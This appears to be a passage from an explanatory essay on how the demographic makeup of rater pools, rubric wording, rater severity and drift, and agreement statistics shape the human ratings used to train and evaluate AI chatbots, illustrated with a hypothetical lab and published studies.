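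Ranks exaggerate small differences, though. Many models in the lower part of the table were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in scores could move one of them several places. Chance should have affected the age, political and ethnic rankings about equally, because the researchers recruited similar numbers for each group. The extra movement between age groups is therefore harder to dismiss as chance than the movement between political groups. The three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies participants for studies like this one and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

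The age differences may also reflect what people talked about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 models. They found that people's backgrounds had some influence on which topics they raised, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. If younger people in HUMAINE asked more questions of a kind that Magistral answers well, they would have ranked it higher even if they had the same taste in answers as older people. This effect would be smaller at a lab that gives its raters a fixed set of prompts than at one whose raters write their own.

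If the age differences carry over to lab raters, outsiders may be focusing on the wrong trait. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35, but public debate tends to be about raters' politics or nationality.

Other differences between groups appear only on particular material. According to research that Orlikowski and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper, LGBTQ raters tend to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters do. Maurer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which more conservative raters gave lower toxicity scores to anti-Black statements, but higher ones to posts in African American English. A pool with more conservatives would therefore be more lenient about some posts and stricter about others.

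Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on disagreement among raters and conclude that the effects of group identity depend on the task. For example, members of a community read gang-related language differently from academics, but demographic traits do not consistently explain how people judge whether two words are similar. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, similarly argue that views on specific topics can differ between demographic groups even when those groupings are irrelevant to most of a dataset.

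An average over a whole dataset can hide such a division almost completely. Suppose that groups A and B make identical choices on 95% of the hypothetical lab's prompts. On the other 5%, which concern immigration, A favours the more restrictive answer in 80% of its ratings and B in 20%. A regression that allows only one average gap between the groups would estimate that gap at 3 percentage points and attribute less than 0.1% of the variance to group membership. Yet on immigration, raising A's share of the ratings from 60% to 90% would raise support for the restrictive answer from 56% to 74%.

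Differences between raters can also be concentrated on borderline cases. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) covers ratings of whether tweets were sexist. It attributes 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets, so differences between raters can explain very little of it. But it also reports that raters from Africa had far lower odds of calling a given tweet sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06.

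Both findings can be true. If half of the comparison group would call a tweet sexist, that factor implies that about 6% of the African raters would. If 99.9% of the comparison group would, it implies that about 98% of the African raters would too. Most of the variance comes from tweets that are clearly sexist or clearly not, and the groups agree about those. A lab's close calls, such as choosing between two competent answers about the minimum wage, are more like the borderline tweets.

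### Why a small share of variance can still move an average

Even on ordinary topics, the composition of a rater pool can matter when background explains little of the variance in ratings. The share of explained variance measures how well group membership predicts one person's rating. A lab that trains on many thousands of ratings is affected by their average tendency, and averaging reduces individual variation while preserving differences shared by a group.

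Suppose that A's ratings average 0.4 standard deviations higher than B's, where a standard deviation is the typical distance between a rating and the average for its group. If *p* is A's share of the ratings and *d* is the gap, the variance that comes from group membership is

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*²

For the 60/40 pool, the variance between the groups is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16, or 0.0384. The variance within the groups is 1 by definition, so group membership explains 3.7% of the total variance (0.0384 / 1.0384). That is well within the range Hu and Collier found in 2024.

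If the lab now raises A's share to 90%, the average rating changes by the change in share times the gap, which is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations. This change is proportional to the gap, whereas the variance formula squares the gap and so makes a modest one look tiny.

| Gap between A and B (standard deviations) | Variance explained in a 60/40 pool | Shift in the average if A's share rises to 90% |
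|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 3.7% | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 8.0% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 13.3% | 0.24 |

A shift of 0.12 is small, but it can change the result when ratings are almost evenly split. If 48% of the original pool's ratings favoured the recommendation over the two-sided answer, and people's leanings follow a bell curve, about 53% would favour it after the change. A lab that combined ratings by majority vote would then record the opposite winner. On a prompt where 80% of the ratings already favoured one answer, the same shift would leave the winner unchanged.

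Individual differences are much larger than this gap, but they tend to cancel out as the lab adds raters. If 25 people rate an answer, their average typically differs by about 0.2 standard deviations from the true average for a pool with the same composition. This difference comes only from which individuals took part, and with 1,000 people it is typically about 0.03. Adding more people in the same 90/10 split does not reduce the 0.12, because the new members of A will rate the same way on average as the existing ones.

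In a small pool, individuals therefore matter more than groups. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a test in which three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between the individual raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance, not counting differences between the models. Removing any one of the three raters could change which model came first, and Claude 3 Haiku's place ranged from first to last. Composition figures are almost irrelevant for a panel like that, since the result depends on three particular people.

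At the hypothetical lab, 50 of the 1,000 raters did most of the work, so the effective number of raters was only about 78. The personal habits of those 50 could easily move the average rating as much as a large change in the mix of raters' backgrounds would.

The 0.4 in this example is an assumption, and real gaps may be smaller. Hu and Collier's percentages combine all the traits that a dataset recorded, so any single trait would usually explain less. If one trait that split raters 60/40 accounted for the whole 10.6%, the gap would be about 0.7 standard deviations; if it accounted for 1.4%, the gap would be about 0.24. Maurer and colleagues' results suggest that for many traits the gap on harmful language may be close to zero once each rater has a separate baseline. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, models tuned on different groups' ratings differed by a few percentage points, which is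 consistent with small gaps persisting when many ratings are combined.

### What composition alone leaves unknown

Even if the lab published how its ratings turned out, an outsider could not work backwards to the groups. Suppose that A supplied 60% of the ratings on the minimum wage prompt, B supplied 40%, and 55% of all the ratings favoured the recommendation. Let *a* be the proportion of A's ratings that favoured it, and *b* the proportion of B's. Then

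0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.55

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values satisfy it. The only other constraint is that both proportions must lie between 0 and 1. A's rate is lowest when *b* = 1, which gives *a* = (0.55 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6, or 25%. It is highest when *b* = 0, which gives *a* = 0.55 ÷ 0.6, or about 92%. B's rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

The table shows four of the possibilities. The last column gives the result if the lab raised A's share of the ratings to 90% and each group kept its rate.

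| A's ratings in favour | B's ratings in favour | All ratings in favour, 60/40 | All ratings in favour, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 55% | 32.5% |
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 25% | 55% | 70% |
| 92% | 0% | 55% | 82.5% |

The published figures could be the same whether group A opposes the recommendation, the groups agree, or group A strongly supports it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether increasing group A's share would raise or lower the overall result.

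A more lopsided pool narrows the range of possible rates for the larger group. If A supplied 95% of the ratings, its rate would have to lie between about 53% and 58%, but B's could still be anything. Outsiders would therefore learn least about the group the lab had nearly left out, which is often the group they are worried about.

Comparing batches of ratings can't reliably fill the gap, because batches can differ in more than their mix of raters. Suppose group A supplied 80% of the ratings in one batch and 40% in another, and group B supplied the rest. In the first batch, 65% of the ratings favoured recommendations over two-sided answers, and in the second, 45% did. If each group behaved the same way in both batches, A favoured recommendations 75% of the time and B 25%. But the first batch might have contained better recommendations, or the lab might have changed the rubric between the two.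 In either case, both groups could have favoured recommendations at the same rate, 65% in the first batch and 45% in the second.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe whole groups. Orlikowski and colleagues, who trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson, warn of a related error in reading studies of raters. Even if white raters are on average more likely to label African American English as toxic, an individual white rater may not be.

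The ratings of different groups usually overlap a lot. If the average ratings of groups A and B differ by 0.4 standard deviations and both distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen member of A, the higher-rating group, would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of B only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

An outsider could also apply a group difference from a published study to the lab's pool, but only if the lab's members of group A resemble the study's. They may not, since the lab may have screened its applicants for agreement with its staff. Even within D3CODE, the two halves of the data shared only about half of their surviving effects. The direct way to learn how A and B rated the minimum wage answers is to see those ratings separated by group.

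## What the instructions to raters decide

Ratings separated by group would show how A and B judged the minimum wage answers under the lab's rubric. Even if the two groups hold different views, their ratings will differ only as far as the rubric lets them act on those views, and outsiders can't use a composition figure to guess what the rubric contains.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of instructing raters. Under descriptive instructions, raters are meant to report their own opinions, so the ratings work like a detailed survey. Under prescriptive instructions, they are meant to set their opinions aside and apply a standard someone else has written. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a social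 media company trying to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

To compare the two, they randomly assigned 60 people in Britain to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Earlier raters had disagreed about all of these posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered that same question with only a brief definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

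Two people from the opinion group gave a post the same label 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was about the same, at 72.5%, among people given a formal-sounding question and a brief definition, but it rose to 93.7% among those given the detailed guidelines. Outsiders who are told only that a lab's raters "follow criteria" can't tell whether the raters had a brief definition or detailed guidelines.

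The three groups would have had identical composition figures: twenty people in Britain, half of them women. But their agreement rates put very different limits on how often men and women could have been completely opposed. If all ten men call a post hateful and all ten women do not, 100 of the 190 possible pairs of raters disagree, or about 53%. Since pairs in the opinion group disagreed 26.1% of the time, men and women could have been completely opposed on up to half of the posts. With the detailed guidelines, the limit was about 12%. The real divisions were probably much smaller than either limit.

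Suppose the hypothetical lab's model gives a borderline answer about whether the city should raise its minimum wage. It gives three arguments for a rise and three against, then concludes that the evidence suggests a modest rise would do more good than harm. Most of group A supports a rise and most of group B opposes one. The table gives invented approval rates for this answer under four different instructions to raters.

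| Instruction to raters | A approves | B approves | 60/40 pool | 40/60 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the answer if you personally think it is good | 80% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Reject answers that recommend a policy on which the main parties disagree | 55% | 35% | 47% | 43% |
| The same rule, plus: a verdict on the evidence counts as a recommendation | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| The same rule, plus: a verdict on the evidence does not count as a recommendation | 98% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

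When the lab asks for opinions, reversing the makeup of the pool changes approval by ten points. Under the bare rule, raters must still decide whether the closing sentence is a recommendation, and people who like its conclusion may be more likely to see it as a neutral summary. Adding one sentence to the rubric settles that question, so the makeup of the pool no longer affects approval of this answer. But whoever wrote that sentence could move approval to 3% or 97%, which no change in the pool could do.

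### What the lab wants raters for

The wording of a rubric can also reveal which of Coyne's three roles the lab has given its raters. A lab that wants raters to extend its own judgement might ask which answer best fits company policy. A lab that wants evidence about public attitudes might ask whether most people would find an answer offensive. A lab that wants to give raters authority might ask whether the system should be able to produce such an answer at all.

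If the lab asks raters to apply company policy, a pool that resembles the lab's staff may be a sign that the process is working. If it asks them what most people would find offensive, a conservative who knows what liberals object to is as useful as a liberal, and the pool's politics matter only to the extent that raters misjudge other people's views.

When raters have authority, the lab is asking for their own views, so a strict company rubric would defeat the purpose. A lab could recruit a perfectly representative pool and then instruct it so tightly that its members had nothing left to decide. Coyne considers this combination of authority and extension inconsistent. An outsider who saw only the figures on the pool's composition would still be impressed by them.

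The low agreement in Röttger and colleagues' opinion group would be a serious fault if the raters were meant to reproduce the designers' judgement, but not if they were meant to represent a divided public.

Many rubrics leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a contractor could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and contractors may have differed in what they did. In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers deliberately let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. OpenAI also wrote more detailed instructions and screened for agreement, so the makeup of the rater pool probably mattered more at Anthropic.

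One lab may need all three roles. Coyne would let designers choose a chatbot's tone, have people with relevant knowledge check its advice on drug doses, and seek democratic input on whether it should take sides in political controversies. A pool of raters that suits one of these tasks may be quite wrong for another, so if a lab publishes a single set of figures on the makeup of all its raters, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the raters suit each task.

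### The same people, asked differently

In the examples so far, the substance of the instructions changed. Smaller changes, which a lab might not regard as part of its rubric, can also alter the ratings.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking people to judge facts gives different results from asking them to judge violations. They invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartment buildings and rules for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if the participant had seen any of the three. Others read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each way.

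People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they judged the facts, though logically the two methods should give the same result. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Giving the participants who judged the facts more context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict might harm someone, whereas a mistaken description seems to do little harm.

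A lab that checks chatbots for political bias faces the same choice. It could ask raters whether an answer favours one side and treat every "yes" as a breach of its neutrality rule, or it could show them the rule and ask whether the answer breaks it. If raters behaved as they did with the school meals, the first method would find noticeably more bias, even with the same pool of raters and the same rule.

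Even the arrangement of the screen can matter. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, all versions covered the same 3,000 tweets, and the five groups had similar demographics.

When one screen asked whether a tweet was hateful and whether it was offensive, people marked 26.8% of tweets as hateful and 51.6% as offensive. When they checked all their tweets for hate speech first and then for offensive language, the figures were 33.5% and 54.4%. Reversing the order of the two passes gave 31.8% and 59.0%. People may have tired by the second pass, or they may have ticked fewer boxes on the shared screen because that took less effort.

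Layout alone changed the share of tweets rated hateful by nearly seven points. For comparison, in the invented example of a close vote on the minimum wage answers, the vote shifted by about five points when group A's share of the ratings rose from 60% to 90%. An outsider with the composition figures and full written definitions for Kern and colleagues' five groups still could not have explained why the groups' results differed.

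These experiments concern labels for single items, but chatbot raters usually choose between two answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared the two formats on 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computing course, scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in each pair. Because the same people did both, the makeup of the pool could not have caused any difference between the formats.

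A rater's scores implied the same preference as that rater's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate verdict. Two different raters who both chose directly agreed 59% of the time. By this measure, changing the format changed the verdict about as often as changing the rater did. However, most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and only 12% of all comparisons were outright reversals. The raters also didn't repeat either format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

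The format also affected which answers people disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the pairs that raters strongly disagreed about in one format also produced strong disagreement in the other. This suggests that some disputes come from the way the lab asked the question, which complicates any audit that looks for group differences in the most disputed answers. The study was small, with two raters per pair, and its instructions were deliberately vague. A detailed rubric might have made the results from the two formats more similar.

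### Rubrics that outsiders have seen

The best-known public rubric is the set of guidelines Google gives the people it pays to judge its search results. Google first published them in 2013, and they reflect what it thinks search users want, according to its *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015). They mainly concern web pages, but in 2025 Google added examples involving AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

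Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the programme, puts the number of raters at about 16,000. Roughly 7,000 were in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Outside vendors employed them, and each had to pass a test on the guidelines.

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) tells raters to represent the people and cultural standards of the place they are rating for, and not to rate by their own opinions, religion or politics. Raters who don't know the place well enough are supposed to tell their employer. These rules make it less likely that North Americans, who are 44% of the pool, impose their tastes on everyone else. The regional counts may therefore be better evidence of where Google tests its search engine than of whose tastes it follows. Outsiders can't learn from the guidelines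 how well raters set their own views aside.

The rubric can also explain ratings without reference to the raters' backgrounds. Google tells raters to apply very high standards to pages that could affect someone's health or finances, and to consider the author's expertise. If raters consistently preferred hospital websites to personal blogs, these instructions would be a simpler explanation than educated people's trust in institutions, which an outsider might blame if they knew only that many raters had degrees.

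Because Google publishes successive versions, outsiders can also see the instructions change. In May 2019, Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) had a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User", and by 2025 the heading referred to people in the rater's locale. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* reported that a December 2019 revision reminded raters not to rate from personal viewpoints. Google could have made these changes without replacing any raters.

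Even so, the rubric shows only what Google wants raters to reward. Google uses the ratings to test and improve its systems, and no single rating moves a page up or down. Google's John Mueller called the guidelines insightful but said they were not a guide to search ranking (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, 2026).

Chatbot rubrics have more often become known through leaks. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini. The contractors could previously skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, but the new instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Someone without medical training might then have to rate an answer about a rare disease. Statistics on the contractors' education would not have revealed the change.

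In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI's training documents for people working on its Grok chatbot included instructions to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Anyone who suspects that Grok's raters pushed it to the right would learn more from that guidance than from knowing how many of the raters were Republicans, because a liberal who followed the instructions would mark down many of the same answers as a conservative would. But a leak usually reveals only one version of a document, and outsiders can't tell how long that version was in use or what other instructions went with it.

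In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health, and published both its rubrics and facts about the physicians who wrote them. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers to 5,000 conversations, and an AI model applied the criteria. Their backgrounds suggest that the criteria draw on wide medical experience. But because the criteria themselves are public, a doctor who thinks that one criterion rewards needless referrals can identify it and recalculate the scores without it. Knowing only where the physicians had practised would not make that possible. HealthBench is a test, so it does not show which rubrics shaped OpenAI's models.

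### Why a strict rubric does not make the pool irrelevant

Who the raters are matters little for clear cases covered by detailed rules. If instructions can make raters agree 94% of the time, a lab might argue that it no longer matters at all, but this is much less convincing for cases the rubric doesn't settle, which are often the ones people argue about.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much a set of principles leaves to the judgement of the person applying it, which they call discretion. They took pairs of answers from two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and had GPT-4o judge which answer better fitted each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty. In 15–20% of the pairs, some principles favoured one answer and some the other, so anyone choosing had to decide which principles mattered more. In other pairs,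 no principle favoured either answer, which left the choice open.

When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful or protecting free speech, though no principle took priority every time. If a rubric listed all 21 principles without ranking them, raters would have to make these choices themselves, and people from different backgrounds might well rank free speech differently.

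Even when the principles did not conflict, raters chose the answer that the principles counted against in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that seems too harsh. Nobody had asked the raters to follow these 21 principles, and some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's mistakes. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, which is hard to accept when the raters had no such text. Its warning that written principles can differ from the ones people enforce in practice is better supported.

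Raters who have written instructions may not read them closely. Eckman and colleagues note that people taking surveys often skip the instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they already know what a term means. Raters are likely to think they know what words like "balanced" and "harmful" mean. People also rely heavily on examples. If every example of bias in a rubric came from the left, raters might overlook bias from the right even though the written rule covered both.

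A lab would have trouble checking afterwards whether its raters had followed the rules. As *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, raters in most projects don't record which guideline they used for each item. Two raters would leave identical records if one rejected the minimum wage answer because it recommends a policy and the other because they dislike the policy. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines will always have gaps and that implicit biases can survive explicit rules, so they recommend a diverse group of raters even when the instructions discourage personal opinions.

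When a strict rubric works, the people who wrote it make the important decisions instead of the raters. Coyne makes a similar point about constitutional AI, a method in which a model replaces human raters and judges answers against written principles. Designers express many of their preferences in a specific list of principles, but hardly any in an instruction as general as "avoid harmfulness". In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, chosen for example because it is representative, picks the principles instead.

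The question of who the lab consulted therefore also applies to the people who wrote the rubric. If a dozen employees decided whether a verdict on the evidence counts as a recommendation, their views could affect the minimum wage answers more than the 1,000 raters' views do, and the 60/40 figure does not include those employees.

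## Strictness, drift and inconsistency among raters

Two raters with the same background and politics, following the same detailed rubric, may still give different scores because one is stricter. If group A's scores for the minimum wage answers are lower than group B's, an outsider may suspect a political disagreement when the cause is a few strict raters in A who scored many of the answers.

Specialists in exam marking have studied such habits for decades and call them rater effects. Five of them matter here:

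- Severity: the rater gives lower scores than other people do, whatever the quality of the answer. The opposite is leniency.
- Centrality: the rater avoids the ends of the scale, so that an excellent answer and a mediocre one get similar scores.
- Halo: one quality colours the rest. A rater who likes an answer's friendly tone also marks it up for accuracy.
- Drift: the rater's habits change, over an afternoon or over several months.
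- Inconsistency: the rater judges the same answer differently on different occasions, with no overall trend.

Figures on who the raters are don't show how they use a scale, so they can't reveal severity, halo effects, drift or inconsistency. Measuring severity requires different people's ratings of the same answers. Measuring halo effects requires separate scores for separate qualities, measuring drift requires dated ratings, and measuring inconsistency requires the same person to rate the same answer twice.

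People with very similar backgrounds can differ a lot in severity. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a paper on model safety, three of the authors each checked 76 answers that an AI judge had labelled unsafe, and found 7, 5 and 15 of them safe. Outsiders told only that the panel was three AI researchers would not know that one was two or three times as lenient as the others. Xu and Jurgens cite research that links leniency to agreeableness and conscientiousness, but labs do not publish their raters' personalities.

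### Separating strictness from quality

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, estimates how strict each rater is and how good each answer is at the same time. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 5 and 6, it assumes that

log-odds of the higher score = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the higher score's probability to the lower score's. The model includes criterion difficulty because high marks may be rarer for accuracy than for grammar. It includes the step term because some moves up the scale, perhaps from 6 to 7, may be harder than others.

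Suppose that raters can only pass or fail an answer, and that its quality exactly balances the other three terms for a typical rater. The log-odds of passing are then 0, which is a 50% chance. For a rater who is one unit more severe, the log-odds are −1, which is about a 27% chance. Severity matters most in close cases like this one. An answer that the typical rater passes 95% of the time would still pass 87% of the time with the stricter rater.

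Centrality, the tendency to overuse middle scores, shows in how far apart a rater's steps are. On a three-point scale with steps at −1 and +1, a rater gives a middling answer the middle score about 58% of the time. A rater whose steps are at −3 and +3 does so 91% of the time.

Two pools with identical composition can therefore produce different scores. In the hypothetical lab's pool, 50 heavy contributors supplied 80% of the ratings. A second lab could have a pool that matches it person for person in age, sex, country and politics, but a supervisor who has trained the 50 heavy contributors to be one unit stricter. The borderline answer would pass 50% of the time at the first lab and about 32% at the second.

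A gap that large probably has a shared cause, such as training. If severity varied among raters only at random, with a standard deviation of one unit, the average severity of a pool with 78 effective raters would typically be about 0.11 units from its expected value. That would change the borderline answer's pass rate by only about 3 percentage points.

Severity can distort results more when strict raters judge one system's answers and lenient raters another's. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) looked for this in data from an early OpenAI project on summarizing news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

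A model called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the adjustment for severity and centrality, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored one of these two models. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a version that included all the systems, and separate fits need not share a zero point. The evidence that the raters differed is therefore stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

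The same data show why halo is hard to detect. The four scores that each summary received were closely related, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of 1. This could be because accurate summaries also tend to be coherent and complete, or equally because raters formed one overall impression and based all four scores on it.

### What choosing between two answers removes

A lab can avoid much of the problem by asking raters to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the qualities of the answers and *s* is the rater's severity, the choice depends on

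(*q*₁ − *s*) − (*q*₂ − *s*) = *q*₁ − *q*₂

When a rater chooses between two answers, the rater's severity cancels out because it applies to both. Gradual drift in severity also cancels out, since the rater judges both answers at about the same time. A plain choice has no scale, so raters can't show centrality, the habit of avoiding a scale's ends. Centrality can return if the lab asks how much better one answer is and uses the reply.

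However, a rater's severity cancels out of a comparison only if it applies equally to both answers. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to a rater's log-odds of choosing an answer. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the log-odds of choosing the longer one are 1, which is a 73% chance. Favouring the first answer, or the one with neater formatting, biases the comparison in the same way. So does the halo effect, if a confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate.

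The lab can randomize which answer comes first, so that raters' habit of favouring one position doesn't favour either answer on average. Length is harder to randomize because some questions need long answers.

Outsiders who look for bias only by comparing groups will also miss any preference that the groups share. If members of A and B like long answers equally, even a perfectly representative pool will favour long answers.

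### Dividing up the variation

Rater effects are one part of the variation in a set of ratings. If several people rate each answer, a statistician can divide the variance into three components:

variance of ratings = item + rater + (item-by-rater and error)

The item component reflects differences in answer quality, and the rater component reflects differences in how strict raters are. The last component combines a rater's particular reaction to an answer with mistakes, and separating the two requires raters to rate some answers again.

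Suppose the hypothetical lab's ratings have a variance of 100, with 50 from items, 15 from raters and 35 from everything else. If members of A score answers 4 points higher on average than members of B, then with a 60/40 split that gap accounts for 0.6 × 0.4 × 4², or 3.84, of the 15. The other 11 or so come from differences in severity between people in the same group, which can't be worked out from the split. If A and B disagree only about particular topics, that disagreement is part of the 35, along with inattention and slips.

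Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, applied this kind of analysis to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had labelled whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and two months later they reviewed the labels. In the researchers' first model, which measured how often a label departed from the consensus, the estimated variance was 0.55 between sentence pairs, 0.09 between people and 0.05 between the two rounds. Most of the variation they could trace therefore came from the difficulty of the items.

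The result was very different when they modelled how often people rejected their own earlier labels. The variance between people was 1.41, and the variance between sentence pairs was close to zero. Some people were much more likely than others to change their minds, and the sentences they were reading made little difference. Four people are too few to estimate such a variance precisely, but the contrast is large.

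### Raters as respondents and interviewers

Survey researchers have dealt with these problems for longer than AI labs have. In the course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) match the parts of a labelling project to the sources of error in a survey. They pair who responds with who labels, and interviewer effects with annotator effects. A rater therefore has two roles, respondent and interviewer, that a survey gives to different people.

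Like a survey respondent, a rater has to understand a question, form a judgement and fit it to the options on the screen, and may take shortcuts. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) describe several that survey researchers have documented. Some respondents give the same answer to every question in a list. Others learn that "yes" brings up further questions and start to answer "no". A rater who has to fill in a form for every answer marked as harmful has the same reason to stop marking them.

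Shortcuts like these could cause drift. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an experiment in which people were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive if it came later in their session. The experiment could not show why, but people may have tired, or a very hateful post may have made the next one seem mild by contrast. If raters scored a lab's old model in January and its new model in June, growing leniency would look like improvement in the model. The usual Rasch model would not correct for this, because it gives each rater a single fixed severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes such models for assuming that the order of ratings doesn't matter.

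Like an interviewer, a rater leaves a mark on many records. An interviewer with an intimidating manner affects every household on the list, and a severe rater affects every answer in the batch. Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost in this way. If each person handles *m* items, and personal habits account for a share *r* of the variance, then

effective number of ratings = number of ratings ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

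The 50 heavy contributors gave 1,600 ratings each, or 80,000 in all. Even if *r* is 1%, those ratings give about as precise an estimate of the average as 4,700 independent ones would. If *r* is 15%, as in the invented split of variance above, the number falls to about 330. More ratings from the same 50 people would barely raise it.

### What agreement statistics show

Labs and researchers often report how far raters agree as evidence that the ratings are sound. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

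alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For example, two raters might label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and disagree on 10. If they use the two labels equally often, chance would produce about 50 disagreements, and alpha is 0.8. If only 5% of their labels are "unsafe", chance would produce about 9.5 disagreements, and alpha is slightly below 0. The raters agree on 90 answers in both cases, but in the second they never agree that an answer is unsafe.

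A low alpha is as hard to interpret as the low agreement among Anthropic's crowdworkers. A high alpha is also ambiguous, because it measures whether raters agree with one another, not whether they are right. Raters who are all equally severe, or equally fond of long answers, can agree perfectly.

Some projects have raters talk through their disagreements, then cite the resulting agreement as evidence of reliability. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a project on detecting unsafe reasoning by AI models, three experts discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus. The paper reports agreement of 0.74 on a similar statistic, Fleiss' kappa, as confirmation that the annotation was reliable. The figure may show that the discussions worked, but three other experts could have reached a different consensus and agreed just as closely.

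AI systems that act as raters can share a bias too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the Rasch model to place nine AI models on a scale of hatefulness that earlier researchers had built from human ratings. All nine flagged hateful features more readily than the median person did, and measuring agreement among the nine could not have revealed this. On a question about violence, their alpha was 0.758, but the steps between the five answers came out in the wrong order, which suggests that the answers did not work as five distinct levels. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to flag comments.

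People and AI systems can also agree somewhat about quality but struggle with different cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people with 17 small open models as raters of 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the correlation was only about 0.15 for which judgements departed most from the Rasch model's predictions. The AI raters were most erratic when judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, and the people when judging whether it was coherent. If a lab uses both kinds of rater, statistics on its human raters don't cover the AI raters' errors.

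### Raters who contradict themselves

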